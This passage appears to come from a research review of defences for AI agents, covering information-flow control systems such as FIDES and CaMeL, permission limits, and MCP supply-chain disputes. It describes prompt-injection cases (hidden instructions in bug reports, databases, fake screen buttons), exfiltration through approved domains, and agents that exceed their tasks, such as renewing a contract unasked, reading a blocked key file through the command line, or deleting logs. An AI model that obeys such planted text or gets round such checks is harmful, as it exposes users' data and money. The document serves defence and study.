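FIDES with policies completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the plain agent with policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 16 points. Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is supposed to prevent.

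CaMeL also did well on this benchmark in 2025. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's attack success rate as near zero and its task completion as still high. Kolluri and colleagues report that systems of this kind reduce completed tasks by up to 30%.

### Harder tests in 2026

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes CaMeL look more useful than it is. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require this, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party. An example would be a shopping site's instruction to log in before paying. The table shows their results for GPT-4o.

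| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Classifier that filters text | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan first, then checks changes to it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
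| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the three other models in the comparison, so its perfect security score here has no practical value. The test was unusually hard for CaMeL because every task required something a fixed plan can't do. The researchers also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way to recover from a blocked step. Real work probably falls somewhere between the two benchmarks. Paying a routine invoice is close to AgentDojo's tasks, while resolving a disputed one over several emails is closer to AgentDyn's. The comparison did not include FIDES, which can change its plan as it goes.

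A newer Microsoft system, PRUDENTIA, is designed to recover some of the lost tasks. The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it sometimes opens an untrusted variable unnecessarily and then can't use the tool it needs. Kolluri and colleagues gave the planner the policies and the current labels, and required it to justify opening a variable. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person for anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a plain agent that needed approval for every important action.

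On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attacks diverted the plain agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which also completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the planner never needed to read what strangers had written.

Systems with several agents have another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The first agent coordinated the work, the second read a database, and the third sent messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request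 as coming from its user. The third agent's planner read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan.

The untrusted text had lost its label as it passed between agents. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two figures probably understates the benefit of multi-CaMeL, because an attacker who knew about the weakness would target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

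Agents that operate a computer through its screen are also hard to protect, because their plans have to allow for many situations. The system in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) writes a plan with branches for what might appear on the screen. An attacker can use a fake button to make the agent take a harmful branch of its own plan, which the researchers call branch steering. The invoice assistant would be vulnerable to a similar attack if its plan were to pay final reminders at once and other invoices on the due date, because anyone can write "final reminder" on an invoice.

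*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a defence that checks the agent's web requests and MCP calls. The paper leaves open how to judge the meaning of free text inside a valid request, and how a planner that can't see the screen should recover when something unexpected happens. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which the quarantined model may return only numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers, or a choice from a list. The user has to approve any free text.

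### Use in products

Companies can now try information-flow control, but mostly in experimental form. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents.

The announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a public report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The program labels the report untrusted and public. The planner reads the report directly, follows the instruction and opens the password file, which the policy allows. The file is labeled private, so reading it makes the context window private too. Because comments are public, the program blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, and the passwords don't leak even though the planner followed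 the attacker's instruction.

Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, and GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results. According to Microsoft, the Copilot agent enforces policies only for selected tools from that server. For other servers, Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that adds the labels.

SC Media's 2026 article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. Microsoft's framework supports the dual-model pattern, but a company that buys a finished agent today will probably not get this protection by default.

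### What the guarantees assume

The designers can prove that a forbidden action won't happen, but the proof depends on several assumptions. The first is that the labels are correct. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted a customer's message into it. A company that labelled its customer database as trusted would have been vulnerable to the ForcedLeak attack, which began with a stranger's entry in a web form.

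Missing labels are another risk. Microsoft's announcement says that FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted, but its documentation says the default is untrusted. The untrusted default is much safer, because a forgotten label then causes a blocked task instead of a successful attack. A company should test which default its version uses.

The designers also assume that tools are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that tool poisoning is outside the scope of their system, as it is for FIDES and CaMeL. The planner reads the currency tool's description as trusted text, so a malicious instruction in it reaches the model that makes the decisions. A malicious instruction in the formatting skill would reach that model too. If the company labelled the skill's instructions untrusted, the assistant couldn't follow them, and the skill would be useless.

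A malicious tool can also do harm without influencing the model. Information-flow control checks what goes into a tool and what comes out, but not what the tool's code does in between, so it would not have stopped the harmful updates in the ETUDE experiment. Chu argues more generally that a control in one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another.

Under Microsoft's scheme, a server may send labels along with its results, so a dishonest server could also label its own answers "trusted". A company using the scheme should therefore accept labels only from servers it has reason to trust, and label results from other servers itself.

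Even with correct labels and trustworthy tools, false information can mislead an agent wherever the policy accepts untrusted data. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person without breaking any rule. A company could require a message's text to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't summarise any email from outside.

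Finally, labels track data but not what an agent's behaviour reveals. Suppose the assistant confirms an early payment date to suppliers only when the company has plenty of cash. The confirmation contains no secret data, but a supplier who receives one learns something about the company's finances. Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude such leaks from their guarantee. Preventing them would mean blocking almost every outgoing message once the agent had read anything secret.

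### The costs, and the designers' replies

The extra computation is fairly small. Microsoft's version of FIDES makes a second model call whenever the planner needs information from a hidden document, but the quarantined model can be a cheaper one, and the planner no longer has to read long documents. On WASP, PRUDENTIA took about as many steps as a plain agent.

Writing the policies takes more work. To add an MCP server to Microsoft's gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. That is manageable for the invoice assistant, which has only a few tools, but it would be a large project for a company whose agents use hundreds. Microsoft's framework has a trial mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything, so a company can find mistakes in its policies before they interrupt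 anyone's work.

Blocked actions also lead to approval requests, and an attacker needs only one careless approval. Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair, because many existing agents already ask a person to approve important actions, but tests of undefended agents count a task as completed however many approvals it would have needed. In their test with o3-mini, a plain agent needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. The same agent with labels needed about 32, and FIDES needed about 19, with similar numbers of completed tasks.

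This is a good argument for companies that now approve every important action by hand. It is weaker for those that let their agents run freely, since any approval would be an added step. The researchers also counted approvals in simulations and assumed that a person would always decide correctly.

PRUDENTIA can further reduce the number of approvals by asking the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each job separately. With OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed about 37 and completed 75.7%. But once the user approves an email, the planner treats all of its text as trusted, including any white text the user didn't see. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of safe approval screens to future work, but suggest showing where the data came from.

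For the invoice assistant, approving individual values is safer than approving a whole PDF. If the planner takes account numbers from the supplier register and checks amounts against the original orders, the clerk needs to approve a value only when an account is new or an amount doesn't match. Someone should telephone the supplier in those cases anyway.

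## What limits the damage when a compromised component gets in?

Pins, scanners, filters and labels each let some attacks through, so a company that follows zero trust assumes that some tool, skill or document is already compromised and limits what an attacker can do with it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. If the invoice assistant can pay any account without asking, the worst outcome is the loss of the company's whole bank balance. If the bank accepts only payments to known suppliers, up to a daily limit, the possible loss is far smaller, even when an attacker controls everything the model reads.

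### Why one permission check is not enough

Joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a scenario in which an attacker uses a compromised low-risk tool to get an organisation's procurement agent to approve payments. The tool has no right to approve payments but the agent does, so the attacker uses the tool to send the agent carefully worded requests. This makes the agent a confused deputy. The payment system receives a valid request from an agent it recognises, and other agents have come to trust the procurement agent's decisions.

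The organisation checked the agent's permissions only at deployment, when it decided that the agent could approve payments. It never checked whether a particular payment belonged to a task someone had given the agent. In another scenario in the guidance, an agent that sorts customer support tickets keeps relying on permissions stored at start-up after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. The attacker can therefore use account-management functions that should have required a new check, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

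Checking every call wouldn't help much if the only rule were that the procurement agent may approve payments. The rule also has to reflect the task. In OpenAI's example, which involves no attacker, an invoice agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. Nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract, but a check on the vendor and amount alone would let the payment through if both were permitted.

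### Identities, credentials and sandboxes

Each agent and tool needs its own identity, usually based on a cryptographic key, so that other systems can tell them apart. According to LeadDev's *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (2026), nearly a quarter of teams reuse human credentials for their coding agents, and only 7% manage agent identity properly. If the invoice assistant logs in as the accounts clerk, it can do everything the clerk can do, and the bank's records can't show which of them made a payment. If it has its own identity, the company can give it fewer rights and cut it off without locking out the clerk. Separate identities don't prevent confused deputy attacks, because the tricked agent acts under its own valid identity.

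Credentials that expire quickly give an attacker less time to use them if they are stolen. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, a person's request creates a task token that records the purpose and limits of the work. The agent's program exchanges this token for credentials that work for one resource and soon expire. The program can keep these credentials out of the model's context window, where an injected instruction might make the model reveal them.

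However, an attacker who still controls the agent can use each new credential as it arrives, so each credential must also give access to only what the task needs. The NSA warns that a user's consent with GitHub's MCP server could cover every private and public repository, which allowed a malicious tool to copy private content into a public one. In May 2026 the NSA also noted that MCP's specification made authorisation optional and did not require tokens to expire.

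A gateway between the agent and its tools can check each call. For the invoice assistant, the rule for payments might be:

allow pay(account, amount) only if the account is in the supplier register, amount ≤ €5,000, and today's total including this payment ≤ €15,000

The gateway sends any other payment to the clerk. The gateway itself looks up the account in the register, which the assistant has no permission to edit. Valenzuela recommends writing down each agent's permitted actions before deployment so that the gateway can check against them. OpenAI advises that the system holding the resource should check as well. If the bank applies the same limits, an attacker who gets around the gateway gains little.

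A sandbox limits what a tool's own code can do on the company's computer, which the gateway can't monitor. Scanners use a sandbox for a short test, but a company can also run a tool in one permanently. The operating system then controls which files the tool can open and whether it can use the network. If the formatting script can open only the one input file and one output file it needs, a hidden line that searches for saved passwords will find none. A sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying emails to its developer, because that tool had to send email to work.

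Restricting one tool protects less than restricting the whole environment. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes PromptArmor's demonstration of an attack on Google's coding program Antigravity. The program's file-reading tools blocked access to a file of access keys, so the model tried to read it through the command line.

Logs show the company which payments to recall and which component to remove, though they don't stop an attack. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to write almost everywhere. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, so the invoice assistant's gateway should keep the log, including the account and amount in every request.

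Valenzuela also suggests honey tokens, which are fake credentials that no legitimate task would use. The company could leave a fake bank password among the assistant's files. If anyone tried to log in with it, the company would know something had gone wrong, even if every other check had passed.

### The dangerous combination

An agent is especially exposed if it reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send information out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and advised users to avoid it entirely. An attacker can hide instructions in the text that make the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident because users connect tools from different sources, and each tool may look harmless alone.

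A single MCP server often has all three abilities. Help Net Security reports that in Noma's 2026 analysis, half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also had the other two. The share of agents with all three could be higher, since an agent may get each ability from a different server. The figure measures exposure and doesn't show how many of these servers attackers have used.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

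- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should operate only with a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's wording is broader than Willison's because "changing state" includes actions, such as making a payment, that can do harm without leaking data.

Meta's main example is an email assistant. Its developer could let it read email only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or have a person check each message before it goes out. Any one of these would prevent a malicious email from making the assistant leak the inbox. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its outgoing connection before it opens internal systems.

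Supply-chain attacks make it hard to rule out untrusted input. Meta describes a coding agent that is allowed to change production systems because it reads only text from filtered sources. If someone poisons one of those sources or changes a tool's description, the agent has all three risky properties (untrusted input, sensitive access and the ability to make changes), even though nobody at the company changed its settings. It is safer to assume that any agent using third-party tools or skills reads untrusted text, and then to limit its access or its actions.

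The invoice assistant has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails, uses the company's financial records and sends payments. The company could split the work between two sessions. The first would read the email and fill in the payment form, with no connection to the bank. The second would pay from the form without seeing the email or the free-text note. A currency code or an account number can't carry an instruction into the second session, but it can be wrong, so the company would still need the supplier register.

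Willison considers outgoing connections the easiest part of the combination to restrict without making an agent much less useful. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods. A list of approved domains is less precise, and attackers have found ways around such lists.

By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to listed domains, but the list included Anthropic's service for developers. PromptArmor's attack gave the agent a key to an attacker's account on that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the account. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a similar test by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant convinced a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for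 a GitHub repository that Mandiant controlled. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal repositories there.

Both attacks relied on the agent using the attacker's credential at an approved service. A gateway that adds the company's own credentials to each request and rejects any others would have blocked them.

Even a choice between permitted links can leak data. Ayush Paul found that Claude's web tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. A site with a separate link for each letter could therefore get Claude to spell out the user's name by visiting the links for its letters in order. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

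### The intrusion that Mandiant investigated

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026) describes an attack on a company that sells online software and apparently lacked several of these limits. The attacker hijacked an active session of an AI coding assistant on a developer's workstation, and the assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned.

After the recommendation went through, the attacker used the developer's session to install a password-stealing program from a poisoned PyPI package. The attacker also took GitHub OAuth tokens, which let a program act on a user's behalf, and released a self-spreading worm called Shai-Hulud into about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm stole the source code and secrets stored there. The attacker then poisoned a package under the company's official name, causing a second infection when another employee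 downloaded it.

Mandiant recommends checking every package an assistant suggests against approved lists and hashes, keeping credentials away from the assistant's extensions, and routing downloads through internal repositories. The table applies the wider set of measures to each step of the attack. It is a reconstruction, since nobody has rerun the attack with these measures in place.

| Step | What could have stopped or limited it | What this depends on |
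|---|---|---|
| The attacker takes over the session | Unknown | How the attacker did it |
| The assistant recommends a poisoned package, which then runs | A list of approved packages and their hashes, checked at each installation | A careful review of the listed packages |
| The program looks for passwords and tokens | A sandbox that contains none | Packages also install and run inside the sandbox |
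| The attacker takes GitHub tokens | Short-lived tokens that a separate program keeps and adds to requests | The attacker can't control that program too |
| The worm spreads to about 100 repositories | Tokens that work for one repository, checked at every change | The developer's other credentials are equally narrow |
| The worm sends out code and secrets | A gateway that allows only the company's own accounts on outside services | All traffic passes through the gateway |
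| The attacker poisons the company's own package | A separate identity for publishing, and a second person's approval | The publishing key is not on the developer's workstation |
| Another employee installs the package | A pin to a reviewed version | The employee doesn't accept the new version automatically |

The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) notes that the public case study doesn't explain how the attacker took over the session or when the intrusion happened. If the attacker had full control of the workstation, they could have used the developer's own access even if the assistant had none. A sandbox around the assistant would then have done little, but narrowly scoped tokens would still have limited the worm.

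Mandiant also doesn't make clear whether a person approved the poisoned package. If the developer clicked "yes", human approval was already in place and failed to stop it.

Routing downloads through an internal repository would probably have helped against the outside package but not against the second infection, which came from a package with the company's own official name. An internal repository might well have supplied that package as trusted.

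### What the invoice assistant could lose

Some invented figures show how much permissions can matter. Suppose the company has €300,000 in the bank and 80 suppliers. It pays ten invoices a day. Eight are for less than €5,000 each and total about €12,000, and the other two are larger.

With broad permissions, the assistant uses the clerk's permanent bank password and can pay any account. With narrow permissions, the gateway and the bank enforce the payment rule above, the assistant can look up only the supplier whose invoice it is processing, and its bank credential expires after ten minutes. Suppose that in both cases an attacker takes control in the morning and the company notices that evening.

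| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Most money the assistant can pay out without the clerk | €300,000 | €15,000 |
| Possible recipients | Anyone | The 80 registered suppliers |
| Suppliers whose bank details the attacker can see | 80 | At most 10 |
| Passwords that a malicious formatting script can read | All those saved on the computer | None |
| How long a stolen bank credential works | Until someone changes the password | At most ten minutes |
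| Payments the clerk has to approve | None | Two a day |

The €15,000 is also easier to recover, because it can only go to real suppliers. An attacker profits only by being a supplier or controlling a supplier's bank account.

These limits can reduce the expected loss more than a better filter. If an attacker makes one good injection attempt every working day, and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is 39%. If the first success causes the greatest possible loss and the company then stops the attacks, the expected loss is 0.39 × €300,000 = €117,000 with broad permissions and 0.39 × €15,000 = €5,850 with narrow ones. With broad permissions, a filter that let through only a tenth as many attacks would reduce the expected loss to just under €15,000. The amounts depend on the invented figures, but the payment limit still holds when an attacker gets past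 the filter.

Limits also help when nobody is attacking. In another of Mandiant's cases, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions. A limit on payments would not have prevented these charges, so the company also needs a limit on how many calls the assistant can make.

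### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

A person who has to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Auto Mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, caught 89%.

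The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects and may have been less careful. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product does better than people. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is strong evidence against relying on a person to review a long series of commands.

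Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about an agent's own accidents. For example, a malicious package could tell the agent to run a second package before testing the software. The command would look like ordinary preparation, but the second package would steal all the data it could reach. Willison doubts that any automatic reviewer could catch this and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The Mandiant intrusion supports this preference, because a poisoned package also got in through a coding assistant, and the credentials within reach let the attacker go much further.

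Approval also takes time. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Stopping at every command would remove much of the benefit of an agent that works for hours or runs in the background.

The joint guidance recommends human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where mistakes would have serious consequences, and recommends that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions these are. The invoice assistant takes about six steps per invoice, so approving every step would mean 60 requests a day. With the payment rule, the clerk gets two requests a day and has time to compare each with the original order or call the supplier. The approval screen should take the account and amount directly from the payment request, because a compromised assistant could write a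 reassuring but false summary.

Restricting an agent's connections can make it less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but it doesn't stop injected text from affecting an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode isn't meant for everyone, but people at higher risk would find the protection worth losing some functions. Developers seem reluctant to accept a similar loss of function in coding agents. LeadDev reports that 81% of teams give these agents write access and 7% keep them read-only.

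Restricting network connections barely limits the invoice assistant, because it needs to reach only its model provider, the mail server, the currency tool and the bank. The same restrictions would be much more limiting for an agent that researches new suppliers on the open web. The company could run that agent separately, with no access to the mailbox or the bank, and let it browse freely.

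## Who has to do the checking?

Six parties could check what the invoice assistant relies on: the author of a component, the operator of the registry, the maintainers of the protocol, the maker of the agent, the company that deploys it and the user. Each knows something the others don't, so none of them can do all the checking. In several disputes in 2026, one party argued that a check was someone else's job. The company that deploys the agent has to do whatever checking the others leave undone, though it often can't see the code.

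### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see or control | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Component's author | The source code, and which versions are genuine | Which other tools and data will share the context window |
| Registry's operator | Every upload, and patterns across thousands of components | What a component downloads later, and which files the agent really installs |
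| Protocol's maintainers | The rules and development kits that everyone uses | Individual components, and how companies use them |
| Agent's maker | Through its program, the installed files and every tool call | Whether a particular payment is correct |
| Company that deploys the agent | Its suppliers, its payment limits and the tools it has approved | The code on other firms' servers |
| User | The purpose of the task | Hidden settings, and most of what the agent reads |

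A case from October 2026 shows why the author and the registry need each other. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the security company Phorion found a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Open VSX, a public registry of extensions for code editors. Most of the file looked like the genuine extension, but code added at the start could let an attacker log in to the developer's computer. It ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the user did anything. The makers of the editor Cursor said the copy was available to their users for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them.

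The registry's operator could have scanned the file for malicious code, but only Anthropic knew for certain that it had never released this version. A registry can use that knowledge only if the author shares it in a form a program can check, such as a signature.

Registries also differ in how much they check. OX Security, which sells security software, reports in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that it submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP registries and nine accepted it. One submission per registry is too few to estimate how many malicious servers each one lets in, but the result shows that a listing is weak evidence that a server was reviewed.

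Agent makers don't promise such a review either. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but says in its documentation that it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server". It encourages companies to write their own servers or use providers they trust, and lets them restrict which servers their employees can run. It also warns that reading a project's settings file doesn't reveal every server, because plugins can add more.

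Some checks are possible only inside the agent, such as confirming that an installed plugin is the pinned version. This check was missing in Plugin4Shell.

### The dispute over local MCP servers

An MCP server can run on another firm's computer or on the user's own. The agent's settings contain the command that starts a local server, and the agent program runs this command with the user's permissions. Developers call the connection between the two programs STDIO because it uses standard input and output.

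In April 2026 OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits run whatever command the settings contain. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after running it. An application that lets strangers change these settings therefore lets them run commands on the computer it runs on.

OX ran commands on six live platforms and obtained more than ten CVEs rated high or critical. It also estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable and that the affected software had more than 150 million downloads. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls the download figure plausible but unverified, because automated systems inflate such counts. Running commands on six live platforms is much better evidence of a real problem than the estimates are.

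OX Security argues that the kits' maintainers should fix this, because one change to the kits would protect every application built on them. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes OX's researchers as writing that "Developers are not security engineers". They don't expect tens of thousands of developers to each discover the danger in a kit they trust. OX suggested two changes to Anthropic. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, developers who wanted to run arbitrary commands would have to turn on a setting labeled as dangerous.

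Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. In a statement to OX that ITPro also quotes, Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability "as it requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic considers the design a secure default and leaves developers to clean the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this description comes from OX. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO connections.

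Anthropic has a good technical case for its position. The connection exists to start a program, and a program that someone has chosen to run can already do harm. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy makes this point about malicious local servers and adds that the connection "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs a server with reduced permissions has to enforce those limits themselves. According to Patch Day Alert, the security company ARMO similarly argued that a local server is no more dangerous than an npm package and that teams should treat it with the same care.

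The two sides are partly talking about different situations. Anthropic's argument is convincing when a developer picks a server and installs it, because that person decided to run the code. It is much weaker for a website that lets visitors enter server settings, because the owner of the computer never agreed to run a visitor's command. OX found 915 copies of one such program, LangFlow, on the public internet, where anyone could take over the server without logging in. LangFlow's makers designed it for local use, so the people who put it online share the blame.

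A coding agent that can edit its own settings file falls between these situations, because injected text could lead it to add a malicious server. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* says that the coding tool Windsurf made such a change without asking, while Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked for at least one approval. Anthropic's statement about permission for "the file change" seems to refer to this situation, but the statement doesn't address the objection about websites.

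An approval protects users only if they can see what they are approving. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a flaw in the dialog that the code editor VS Code showed before installing an MCP server. The dialog displayed five fields, but the editor also saved five that it didn't show, and an attacker could use those to make the server run their code. Version 1.119.1 of VS Code fixed the flaw. MCP's own guidance, as Penligent summarises it, recommends showing users the exact command and warning them that it will run code on their computer.

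The most informative case is Flowise, a program for building AI applications. Its developers filtered input, as Anthropic asks developers to do, by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got past the filter in one step by misusing a permitted command. OX takes this as proof that developers can't solve the problem one application at a time. But an attacker might use the same method to get past the list of permitted commands that OX proposes for the official kits. This supports what VentureBeat calls Anthropic's strongest reply, that filtering would either break the connection or move the malicious part one layer down.

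A list of complete commands, with nothing for the user to fill in, would avoid this weakness but make the kits less flexible. The "dangerous" setting would be a smaller change. A careless developer could still switch it on, but it would warn developers about a risk that some of them evidently missed. Developers can also add an effective check without any change to the protocol. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests because it had one.

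Anthropic may no longer be able to settle the matter alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing product, OX first contacted Anthropic the following month.

A related dispute in August 2026 was about how long permission lasts. A researcher at Immersive Labs showed that a proposed change to a software project could add a local server, which started when a developer opened the project in Claude Code. The developer had trusted the folder before the change existed. According to The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude Code RCE Flaw Can Turn Pull Requests Into an Attack* (2026), Anthropic replied that trusting a folder also covers content added to it later. This rule is clear, but it is the opposite of zero trust, which would require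 checking the added content too.

### OpenCode and remote servers

At the end of August 2026, Pillar Security privately reported that a malicious remote MCP server could attack developers through OpenCode, and included everything needed to reproduce the flaw. A month later, OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, confirmed that it had received the report but said malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine. A threat model describes the attacks that a product's maker intends to defend against.

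OpenCode's security policy takes the same position. It places external servers that a user configures outside OpenCode's trust boundary, and states that the permission system doesn't isolate anything. Users who need isolation should run OpenCode in a container or a virtual machine to separate it from the rest of the computer.

This position is harder to defend than Anthropic's. Someone who installs a local server chooses to run its code, but someone who connects to a remote server expects only answers from it. The invoice assistant's company agreed to receive exchange rates from the currency firm, not to let that firm run programs on its computer. The MCP project's policy also distinguishes between the two, excluding some attacks between local programs but still accepting reports about flaws in its kits that a remote connection can reach.

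Anomaly fixed the flaw even though its threat model treated the problem as out of scope. Pillar Security rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10 and says the important part of the fix was an update to a library that OpenCode used. The new version also checked web addresses more strictly, but a malicious address could have passed that check. The threat model may explain why Anomaly published no advisory, though Infosecurity Magazine gives no reason.

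Component makers also exclude some threats. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers tool poisoning and rug pulls but leaves out flaws in the underlying AI model. Each exclusion is understandable, since HashiCorp, for instance, can't fix someone else's model. But OpenCode's maker doesn't defend against malicious servers and HashiCorp doesn't defend against a misled model, so a company that combines the two products has to cover both gaps itself, for example with a gateway and a sandbox.

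### What security agencies recommend

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published joint guidance that divides the work by role. Its advice on design is mainly for developers, its advice on building and testing is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. A small company that assembles its own agent from a model, a few tools and a skill is both developer and operator, so all of the advice applies to it.

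For third-party components, the agencies recommend:

- verifying that each component comes from a trusted source and is up to date
- keeping a trusted registry of these components
- consulting official guidance on software bills of materials when buying an agent
- allowing only approved tools and versions, and regularly verifying that they are secure
- writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language

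The guidance also recommends filters for prompt injection, but says input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sending payments probably doesn't qualify, so the invoice assistant's company could let the assistant prepare payments and have the clerk send them.

The NSA's paper on MCP, from the same month, is more critical of the protocol. It quotes MCP's documentation as saying the protocol "cannot enforce" its own security principles. It also objects to changes made without new approval, which could let a server approved to look up the weather read sensitive files later.

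The NSA advises companies to choose actively maintained MCP servers, audit their code, and keep an inventory of versions and known flaws. It also advises them to scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers and to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if they have reviewed the tool. The NSA suggests adding signatures and expiry times to messages so that an attacker can't alter a request or resend it later. It warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature.

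For private data, the NSA prefers local servers, which reduce the risk of leaks and let a company inspect and pin the code. But a local server runs on the company's computer, usually with the user's permissions, which is the central danger in the OX dispute. The NSA therefore also recommends a sandbox for each tool, and the two recommendations work well only together.

Both documents refer to OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks. The joint guidance tells operators to use the lists from OWASP's generative AI project when working out how their agent could be attacked, and the NSA recommends OWASP's rules for protecting sessions. These lists help a company notice a risk it had overlooked, but they don't show that a particular agent is safe. The joint guidance also recommends NIST's zero trust architecture, which is voluntary for private companies. It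 describes the standards relevant to agents as immature.

### How much evidence supports the advice?

The NSA supports its advice with incidents and demonstrations, which show that the attacks are possible but not how well the defences work. The joint guidance gives no test results for its recommendations on third-party components. Experiments by other researchers provide some of the missing evidence.

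| Recommendation | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
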